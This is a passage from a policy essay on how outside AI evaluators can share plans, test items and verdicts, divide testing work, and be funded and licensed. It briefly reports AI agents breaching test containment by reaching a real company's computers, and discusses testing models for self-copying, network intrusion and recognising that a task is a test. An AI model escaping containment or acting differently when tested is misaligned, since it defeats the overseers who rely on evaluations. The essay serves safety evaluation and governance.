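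| Methods, such as prompts and scaffolding | Others can reproduce a success | Everyone copies the same error, or attackers get a working method | General tools at any time, new elicitation methods after separate testing |
| Test items | Others can check the questions for mistakes | Items leak into training data, and some contain hazardous knowledge | After testing, with a few vetted teams, and never the whole set |
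| Raw results, such as scores and transcripts | Others can find faults in the test | Early failures discourage other teams, and transcripts may reveal a developer's secrets | Once every team has recorded its verdict |
| Verdicts | Decision-makers get a quick answer | Other teams copy it | Once every team has recorded its own, together with the evidence |

### Plans, methods and test items

Teams lose little by sharing their plans early. The main obstacle is that their contracts with developers may forbid them to reveal even that an unreleased model exists. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) suggests that developers could give each version of a model an arbitrary label, which would identify the version without revealing how it works. Two teams could then tell whether they were testing the same version. A label would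 also make it harder for a developer to show evaluators one version and release another.

Sharing a new elicitation method is riskier while other evaluators are still testing, because they may drop their own approaches to try it. After they finish, they can use it to check the result. Publishing the method is a separate decision, because a prompt that gets a model to help testers plan an attack will also work for attackers.

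Test items lose their value once a model has trained on them. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian AI Safety Institute paper published by Canada's industry department (ISED), advises evaluators never to release a whole test set. They need to hold back a large share because developers can use the public items to generate similar practice questions. The private items also serve as a control. If a model answers 90 percent of the public items correctly but only 60 percent of equally hard private ones, it has probably learned the public ones in training.

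Test questions can also leak even if nobody publishes them. If a team tests a model on the developer's servers, the developer can record every question. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne give this as a reason why OpenAI's o3 was tested only on a "semi-private" version of the reasoning test ARC-AGI, while another set of questions stayed fully hidden. A team that lends its questions to three others, each working with a different developer, may therefore expose them to three more companies.

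Some items are dangerous in themselves, such as a question whose reference answer explains how to make a weapon. The Canadian institute would show these only to vetted people with a legitimate need. Everyone else would get a description of how the evaluators wrote and checked the items, perhaps with harmless examples.

Each extra copy of sensitive information also gives thieves another target. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key it used to run public AI models. In May, attackers tried to reach its internal data through an entry point METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it counted both incidents as near misses.

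### Results and verdicts

Sharing raw results is the best way to find errors, such as the one that lowered Singapore's math score in 2024. But sharing them early in testing can lead everyone to give up on a method too soon.

Verdicts are easier to share than raw results, but also easier for other evaluators to copy. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that people can't develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgment. Cotra is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, where measurement methods aren't settled and companies seldom make claims precise enough to check. The argument also applies to biology tests with open-ended answers, where the verdict depends heavily on the grading.

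Sometimes a company has to keep evidence confidential. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared a private version of its report with METR and could redact any non-public information from the review. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material, so other evaluators could judge how much they had to take on trust. A one-word verdict would have hidden a disagreement between METR and Anthropic. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

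### A framework for government institutes

Government institutes have an extra reason for caution, because a leak could harm national security. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposes a framework for what the British and American institutes should tell the rest of the international network. For any information that would be useful to share, an institute asks two questions. Could it include sensitive or proprietary material? Could a leak increase risks to national security? The answers put the information in one of three categories:

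- "No brainers" get a clear no to both questions, and the institutes should share them by default. One example is software for running tests, such as AISI's Inspect.
- The "gray area" covers cases where an answer is unclear, which the institutes should decide one at a time. Detailed evaluation methods would let more institutes run a test, but they could also help an attacker draw the same dangerous ability out of a model.
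- "High trust" information gets a yes to at least one question. Test results from a model that its developer has not yet released are an example, because sharing them could cost an institute the developer's cooperation. The institutes should not share this information with the whole network for now, though they might share it with a trusted ally.

Thurnherr's framework is sensible for thinking about leaks but a poor guide to keeping teams independent. Thurnherr warns that too much sharing could create a research "monoculture", but leaves that risk out of the framework. Shared software therefore counts as a "no brainer", although a fault in it would affect every institute that uses it.

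The framework also makes it hard to pool results before a model is released, when they would be most useful. A developer needs the evaluators' combined findings to decide whether to release the model, but these findings are "high trust" information. Under Thurnherr's default rules, ten institutes could not pool them, though two close allies might. Thurnherr expects the categories to change, for instance if governments gain more power to make companies share information.

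### What evaluators share now

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science began in November 2024 and has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It took its present name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, according to *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, an announcement from Britain's science department (DSIT). Britain became the network's coordinator.

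In its July 2026 guidance, NAAIMES asks outside evaluators to record or report:

- the purpose of the test, the ability it measures and what it leaves out
- the exact model version, the company running it and the settings
- whether the safeguards were on, and any attempts to get around them
- each change they made during elicitation, with the reason and the effect, including settings they tried and dropped
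- the uncertainty in the scores
- any sign in the model's output that it had identified the task as a test

Evaluators should also keep full logs of what the model received, wrote and did. A record of the settings they abandoned could be especially useful to other teams, who would otherwise see only the approach that worked best. But NAAIMES sets no timetable for sharing these records with other evaluators.

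Several network members published posts responding to UK AISI's February list of open questions. The Canadian institute's post, which advises on who should see what information, distinguishes between the public, developers, and trusted bodies such as governments and designated evaluation networks. An evaluator that finds a way around a model's safeguards could send the details to the developer and to government institutes, and give the public only a general description. It is less clear where a small nonprofit testing the same model belongs, and someone would probably need to designate it as trusted before it could see the details.

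Private evaluators have their own network, the AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce founded and chairs. Transluce's *Governance* page dates the forum's standard for independent evaluations, AEF-1, to December 4, 2025. Transluce, METR and SecureBio were early adopters. The standard's checklist covers matters such as whether the developer controls the evaluator and whether the evaluator has disclosed conflicts of interest.

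In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, with more than 100 signatories. The signatories want each leading AI company to host several evaluation organizations and encourage them to share how their conclusions differ. They also ask for narrower non-disclosure agreements and a time limit on redactions. If companies accepted these terms, evaluators could compare results without breaking their contracts.

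The forum's members may be less independent of one another than they look. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out that many of the twelve member organizations share funders and have exchanged staff with one another and with AI companies. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) adds that the AEF-1 checklist includes a question on whether evaluation staff currently work for the developer or a direct competitor, which misses recent jobs and pending offers. In one assessment of Anthropic, the answer was "No" even though an evaluator was discussing a job with the company. Such ties don't prove that anyone's results are wrong, but they could give several members the same blind spots.

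Two governments can share more with each other than ten can. On October 13, 2026, Britain and Canada renewed an agreement to share information. The British Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) promises regular exchanges on what the most advanced models can do and how to test them. Sensitive reports can go through the channels of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance that also includes Australia, New Zealand and the United States. The two countries are only "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, so it is too early to tell whether their institutes will test the same models or when they would compare results.

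### Test separately, then pool

The models and experiments on communication suggest that evaluators could register their plans openly, test separately, seal their verdicts, and then pool their data and investigate disagreements by a fixed date. No group of evaluators seems to have used this whole procedure. The best support for it comes from the experiments in which groups with intermittent contact did well, but those groups were looking for short routes between points, not testing AI models.

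Suppose a developer gives three teams two weeks with an unreleased model, and all three want to know whether it can break into a company's network without help.

1. Before day 1, each team registers the ability it will test for, its general approach, its staff, the label of the model version and the result that would count as a success. Teams A and B both planned to work on prompts, so B switches to retraining the model. C will build its own scaffolding. The developer agrees in the contracts that the teams may exchange data.
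2. From day 1 to day 8, the teams test separately. They can tell one another about problems with access, such as a server that cuts off long answers, but they don't discuss scores.
3. At the end of day 8, each team writes down its verdict, its success rates and how confident it is, and seals the document.
4. On day 9, the teams open all three documents and exchange transcripts, code and as many test items as they safely can.
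5. From day 9 to day 12, they investigate disagreements. On day 13 the developer can correct factual errors, and on day 14 the teams deliver a joint report that includes the sealed verdicts.

A team can seal its verdict by giving the document to someone all three trust. It can also publish a hash, a short code that a standard formula computes from the document. Nobody can reconstruct the document from the code, but changing one word would change the code, so the others can check later that the team has not rewritten its verdict.

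In this invented example, the model solves 6 of A's 40 tasks, 7 of B's and 19 of C's. The gap between A and B could easily be chance, so nobody investigates it, but C's lead over both is too large for chance to be a likely explanation. C's tasks might be easier, so on day 9 A runs them with its own software. The model solves only 8, so the tasks are not the main cause. The transcripts then show that A and B used the same free software, which stopped the model after 30 commands. A raises the limit, and by day 11 the model has solved 18 of A's own tasks.

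A and B now change their verdicts, and the joint report gives their reasons. If the teams still disagree on day 12, they report all three verdicts, and the developer should prepare for the highest success rate that a second team could reproduce. The fixed date keeps disagreements from delaying the report. Comparing the sealed verdicts across several models would also show how often one team finds a dangerous capability that another misses.

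The drawback is that the teams stop their separate searches after eight days. Suppose that a team's chance of finding a real capability in d days is 0.7(1 − e^(−0.2d)), and that different approaches succeed or fail independently. After eight days, the chance that at least one of three teams has found it is 0.91. Teams that share everything from the start could search for twelve days, which raises the chance to 0.95 if they keep to different approaches. But if sharing draws all three to the same approach, their chance is at most 0.70. Testing separately is therefore better if the chance that sharing draws them together is more than about 15 percent, even if the teams find nothing new after day 8.

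The answer is different for slow work, such as a long attack on a simulated network. If the 0.2 in the formula falls to 0.05, eight days of separate testing give a chance of only 0.54, while teams that share from the start reach 0.58 even if they all end up on one approach. Testing separately for eleven days and leaving one for comparison gives 0.65, but one day may be too short to find out why the teams' results differ.

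Each part of the procedure has some precedent. NAAIMES calls preregistration best practice, which means approving the experiments and a draft report before the model arrives. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, a step-by-step protocol for AI evaluations, has teams register a plan and then explain any departure from it, which makes it harder for them to report only the results that suit them. The closest precedent for pooling in AI testing is the 2024 pilot by the American, British and Singaporean institutes. The Event Horizon Telescope project is a precedent for working separately first. In physics, the two teams that found the Higgs boson at CERN in 2012 analyzed their own data separately and later combined their measurements.

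### When a danger can't wait

A team that discovers an urgent danger on day 3 should not keep it secret until day 9. The procedure therefore needs an exception, and the teams should agree on its terms when they register their plans, so nobody has to invent a rule during an emergency.

If containment fails during a test, the team should stop the test and immediately tell the developer, any affected company and the other testing teams. An example of such a failure is an AI agent reaching a real company's computers, as OpenAI's agents did with Hugging Face. The other teams need to know because their test environments may have the same weakness.

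The second is a success above the agreed danger threshold with a model that people can already use, even if only the developer's own staff. The team should alert the developer and a government contact named in the contract, and let a coordinator decide whether to tell the other teams. The coordinator could ask one of them to reproduce the result and leave the third to continue its own search. If nobody outside the test has access to the model yet, the finding can usually wait until day 9, since the developer won't release the model before day 14.

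Similarly, clinical trials often have a separate committee that sees interim results the doctors running the trial do not. The committee can recommend stopping the trial early if the treatment is doing harm.

This exception should do little damage to the teams' independence. Failing to find a capability is never an emergency, so the early failures that can discourage other teams from trying a method would stay sealed. An early success could still tempt the other teams to copy the method that worked, so the coordinator should tell as few testers as possible.

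The developer may change the model in response to an alert, but it should keep the old version available under its original label until day 12. Otherwise, the three sealed verdicts will be about different models.

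## Who should direct and pay for the division of work?

In the three-team example, team B switched from prompting to retraining because team A had already chosen prompting, though team B might have preferred not to switch. A planner could order such a switch, but no planner would be needed if team B expected to gain from it.

### Can credit replace a planner?

Kitcher's prize hunters divided themselves among methods fairly well because each avoided the crowded ones. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Strevens uses this idea to defend the "priority rule", which gives scientists credit only for results, and only if they get them first. He argues that the rule works especially well when a second success would add little to the benefit of the first.

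*Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* (Rubin and Schneider, 2021) gives an example with 100 scientists and two research programs. If n scientists join the better program, it succeeds with probability n/(n + 10), and the other succeeds with probability (100 − n)/(150 − n). The chance that at least one succeeds is highest, at 92.2 percent, when 70 scientists join the better program and 30 the other. If all 100 join the better program, the chance is 90.9 percent. Under the priority rule, scientists consider their chance of getting the credit as well as the program's chance of success, so some of them choose the less promising program.

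Rubin and Schneider doubt that this leads to the best division in practice, because credit depends on who hears about a discovery and from whom. For example, James Sakoda published a computer model of segregation one issue before Thomas Schelling published a special case of it in the same journal, but most people call it the Schelling model. In Rubin and Schneider's simulations, scientists chose programs partly by how often people from their own social group got credit there. The community started at the best division and quickly moved away from it.

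A more basic problem in capability testing is that the priority rule gives little credit for a test that finds no danger, even though a developer may release a model because of it. The rule gives even less credit for confirming another team's finding. Yet in the earlier example, a second independent test that found nothing lowered the chance of a hidden capability from 29 to 14 percent. Strevens's defense of the rule assumes that later successes add little, which isn't true of tests that others rely on for safety.

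Credit also draws too many teams to dangers that they expect to find. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a model can break into networks and a 5 percent chance that it can copy itself to another server. The two abilities are equally dangerous, and each team independently finds a real one with probability 0.6. If n teams test for hacking and each is equally likely to be first, a team's expected share of the credit is

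0.5 × (1 − 0.4^n) / n

A team that tests for self-copying alone can expect credit of 0.05 × 0.6, or 0.03. A team seeking credit would therefore not gain by testing for self-copying until sixteen others were testing for hacking. A planner would assign the fourth team to self-copying, because a fourth hacking test adds only 0.019 to the expected number of discoveries. These figures are invented. Credit divided the work much better in Kitcher's example because the two methods were more equally promising.

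### Waiting for someone else to explore

Teams may also avoid an uncertain test because they can learn from another team's results. *Strategic Experimentation* (Bolton and Harris, 1999) analyzes people who choose between two options and can see one another's results. Information is then a public good, meaning that everyone benefits from it no matter who produces it, so each person has a reason to let others explore. The paper also describes an opposing "encouragement effect", in which people explore more now because their results may lead others to explore sooner.

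Cripps, Keller and Rady (2003), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, study a simpler version. A familiar option pays s per week. An uncertain option pays nothing if it is bad, but if it is good, it produces occasional breakthroughs worth g per week on average. The first breakthrough proves that the option is good. Until then, everyone becomes less optimistic as the weeks pass. Someone working alone gives up when their belief that the option is good falls to

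μs / ((μ + 1)(g − s) + μs)

Here μ is the rate at which payoffs lose value with delay, divided by the rate of breakthroughs.

Suppose five teams could try a new elicitation method. Familiar tests yield one unit of useful findings per week. If the new method works, it yields two per week, with a breakthrough every ten weeks of work on average. Findings lose about 10 percent of their value for each week of delay, so μ is 1. If the teams initially think the method has an even chance of working, a team working alone would give up after about seven weeks without a breakthrough, when it thought the chance had fallen to 1/3.

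Five cooperating teams learn five times as fast, so μ becomes μ/5. They should continue until their belief falls to 1/7, after about 18 weeks of work in total. But if each team acts in its own interest and all behave alike, Cripps and colleagues show that the five together explore no more than one team would alone. They would then discover a working method 50 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent if they cooperated.

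Cripps and colleagues find that teams do better when members share the burden of exploring more equally, and that by taking smaller and smaller turns, they can explore almost the right amount in total, though still too slowly. Evaluators could take turns being responsible for the least promising test, switching from one model to the next.

Li (2021) is more optimistic in *Strategic Exploration for Innovation*. In Li's model, public knowledge speeds up later discoveries, which gives everyone more reason to explore and can greatly reduce free-riding. Elicitation methods may work this way, because other teams can improve a method once it is public. But a single successful break-in shows that a model can break into that network, so later work on the same question adds little for the team that went first. Evaluators may therefore need less outside encouragement to develop new methods than to check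 for an unlikely danger.

### Why competitors choose similar projects

Even teams eager to explore may choose projects that are too alike. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, model two teams that choose from a range of projects. Unusual projects cost more, and the more similar the teams' projects are, the more likely they are to succeed or fail together. Society benefits only from the better result, and the team that produces it takes the whole reward. Under some further assumptions about symmetry, Dasgupta and Maskin prove that the teams choose more similar projects than would be best for society.

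For example, suppose two teams want to find the same hidden ability and the first to succeed wins a prize. The usual method works with probability 0.5, and if both teams use it, they succeed or fail together. An unusual method works with probability 0.3, independently of the usual one. If both teams succeed, each is equally likely to win.

| Choice of methods | First team's chance of the prize | Second team's chance of the prize | Chance that someone finds the ability |
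|---|---|---|---|
| Both use the usual method | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Second team switches to the unusual method | 0.425 | 0.225 | 0.65 |

The second team would lose slightly by switching, so it stays with the usual method. Most of the benefit of switching would go to its rival, which would become the only winner more often.

This and Strevens's analysis of a similar reward can both be right, though they seem to conflict, because a prize can push some teams out of a crowded field but fewer than a planner would. Dasgupta and Maskin also leave out the value of independent confirmation, which they call "a different matter altogether". Including it would probably make similarity look worse for evaluators, because two teams that use the same method may share a blind spot.

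### When the developer pays

Developers already have a large say in outside testing because they control access to their models. Kalkar and colleagues point out that developers sometimes also commission and pay for the tests. A developer could therefore pay for a hacking test but not a biology test, or arrange for the results to come out after the model's release.

Payment also gives evaluators that want to be hired again a reason to be lenient. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating could go to another agency. Investors relied on ratings that did not reflect the real risk.

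Kalkar and colleagues would instead require companies by law to pay into a pooled fund. An administrator independent of the companies and evaluators would choose the evaluator under published rules. Evaluators would bid by submitting testing plans, and the administrator would compare prices only among bids that met the technical and security requirements. A company could object that an evaluator had a conflict of interest or lacked qualifications, but it could not choose a replacement. The fund would pay evaluators for completing stages of the work, with no bonus for a favorable result or for finding more failures.

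The fund would have five accounts: ordinary evaluations, a protected reserve, shared methods and new evaluators, public reporting, and administration. The reserve would pay for replication, retesting and responses to incidents. Neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto this work, so a second team could check a result even if they objected.

The proposal draws on existing arrangements in other industries, though each has limits as a model:

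| Existing arrangement | Who pays | Limit as a model for AI testing |
|---|---|---|
| US board that oversees company auditors | Public companies and securities brokers, by law | The fees pay for oversight, while companies still choose and pay their own auditors |
| Expert reviews ordered by Britain's financial regulator | The firm under review | The regulator needs a clear rule for when to order one |
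| Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about removed posts | Meta, through a trust that began with $130 million | It depends on Meta to keep adding money |
| International Accord on safety in clothing factories | Clothing brands, on a sliding scale | Brands join voluntarily |
| Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution | The US government and vehicle makers | Project reviewers must be independent of both funders |

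Kalkar and colleagues say that good design avoids "unnecessary duplication", mainly by giving each organization a clear role. They give no rule for deciding which duplication is necessary or how large the reserve should be. But an administrator that saw every bid could notice when two teams proposed the same test. It could then use the rule from search theory and pay for a repeat only where the first team was likely enough to have missed something.

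The fund could still neglect dangerous capabilities. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluation to cover everyday uses of AI, such as tutoring software in schools, and criticize the present focus on catastrophic risk. Tests for biological weapons would then compete with many other tests for the same money. Lawmakers would decide which uses need evaluation and standards bodies would set the test criteria, so testing for a new danger might be delayed until both had acted. Two of the paper's authors work at Humane Intelligence, an AI evaluation company that could benefit from a larger market.

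### A central body

The most direct way to divide the work is to put someone in charge of it. *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) proposed a body that would include developers and outside evaluators and work with governments. It would coordinate evaluations, set standards and advise regulators, including on how to certify evaluators.

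Gruetzemacher and colleagues worried that half of all evaluators might study deception while nobody studied other important risks. Of the six outside evaluators they listed in September 2023, three already worked on deception, and only RAND worked on biological risks. They wanted at least one organization to develop tests for each important risk, and enough total capacity to test every model that needed testing. They also wanted evaluators to check one another's results independently, because the science was still new.

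The strongest argument for a central body is that it can pursue benefits that individual teams ignore. It could pay a team to try an unlikely method from which everyone would learn, or move five teams at once to a method that no team could make work alone. It would also notice quickly if nobody was testing for a danger on its list.

However, if the list left out a danger, every team that followed it would miss that danger. Developers would also be members and might argue against including tests that could delay their products. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that evaluators keep some resources for more speculative risks, which could help them find dangers the list missed.

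The consortium could pay for a repeat test if it had its own money. Compulsory fees would be safer than voluntary ones, because a developer that disliked a repeat test could stop paying a voluntary fee. But international fees would require agreement among governments, and a body that needed every government's approval to change its priorities might be too slow when new models are released every few months.

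### A licensed market

Brundage and colleagues would rely on private auditors, both companies and nonprofits. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" would oversee them using government-approved standards, and could withdraw accreditation from auditors that did poor work. Standard contracts would make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient auditor, and staff would have to wait before moving between auditors and AI companies. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on alternatives to having the audited company pay.

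A market like this could grow with the number of models, and governments would not have to employ all the necessary experts. New firms could enter with methods that established evaluators had ignored. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own measures and adjust the scope of an audit when they found something unexpected. Auditors who used this freedom might discover dangers that a central list had left out.

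An auditor may notice an untested risk, but somebody has to pay for the test, and a developer has little reason to buy one that could delay its product. Gruetzemacher and colleagues warn that if a license requires only that some accredited evaluator approve a model, the least demanding evaluators will attract the most customers. Evaluators may then put less effort into looking for problems, find fewer, and take this as evidence that they don't need to look harder. Accreditation can limit this only if whoever audits the evaluators also checks their tests, perhaps by having another team repeat a sample of them.

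A developer that has passed one audit has even less reason to buy a second. An insurer that would have to pay for the damage might want one, but a pandemic could cause losses far larger than any insurer could cover. For the most severe risks, a government or a compulsory fund would probably have to pay for the second audit.

### Loose coordination

Evaluators can also coordinate without a central body or a license. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) recommends that countries and organizations start by exchanging methods and evaluating models jointly, then gradually make their evidence more comparable. The network of government institutes already does some of this.

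Evaluators can start right away because they need no new law or treaty. Organizations with different funders can also disagree about what matters, which protects against the errors of a single planner. In a field with only a few dozen evaluators, a public list of planned tests would be enough to reveal most of the gaps.

Even when teams see a gap in the testing, each may hope that another will do the unrewarding test needed to fill it, as in the model by Cripps and colleagues. A government institute such as AISI can pay for that test, or for a second check, out of its own budget, and a nonprofit can do so if a donor agrees. Both still need access from the developer, and a small nonprofit may have no money left after its first test.

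Loose coordination works best if at least one member has public money and an explicit duty to test what others neglect. If no member does, a central body is better at making sure someone tests for known dangers. A market is likely to do worst on tests that no customer wants, unless a regulator requires them. These arrangements can be combined. For example, a compulsory fund could buy tests from competing evaluators and leave them free to do other work funded by grants.

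### What the laws do

American lawmakers have mostly chosen to license evaluators or to require independent audits of developers. Their laws use the term "independent verification organization" for an outside evaluator that the government approves.

| Measure | Status | Who must have an assessment | Who may carry it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Signed in September 2026 | Nobody | Organizations that the state designates |
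| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted in July 2026 | Large developers of the most advanced models, every year from 2028 | Competent auditors who are financially independent of developers |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed in May 2026 | Nobody | Up to five organizations in a state pilot |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July 2026 | Large developers every year, and the very largest also every six months | For the six-monthly assessments, organizations licensed by the Department of Commerce |

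California's law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 1, 2028, to set out how organizations can gain and lose designation as evaluators. A designated organization may charge the company it assesses market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result, so the company can still choose its evaluator. Designated organizations must report their methods to the state each year. These reports could help officials notice if all the organizations were using the same test, but the law does not require anyone to act on that.

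The law also directs the agency to minimize "duplicative compliance obligations", partly by accepting reports that organizations prepared for similar rules. This could save a lot of paperwork, but if several governments accept the same report, several authorities may appear to have checked a model that only one team has tested.

Illinois creates the strongest demand for outside work because it requires audits that cover catastrophic risk. Connecticut relies on an incentive instead. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a company that passes verification can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. This may persuade companies to seek one assessment, but it gives them little reason to pay for a second that might contradict the first.

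The federal bill, which Kalkar and colleagues call the FRONTIER AI Act, would do the most to build a national market. PolicyRisk's *HR9925* reports that the bill includes rules on conflicts of interest and would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, monitor the market's capacity. The Office might notice a shortage of evaluators, but evaluators can leave a particular danger untested even when there are enough of them.

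None of the four measures seems to divide the work among evaluators or set aside money for repeating tests. Illinois could require a large developer to have an audit every year without anyone deciding whether five auditors should all use the same hacking test. The federal bill was introduced on July 23 and sent to committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it and could then add money for repeating tests.
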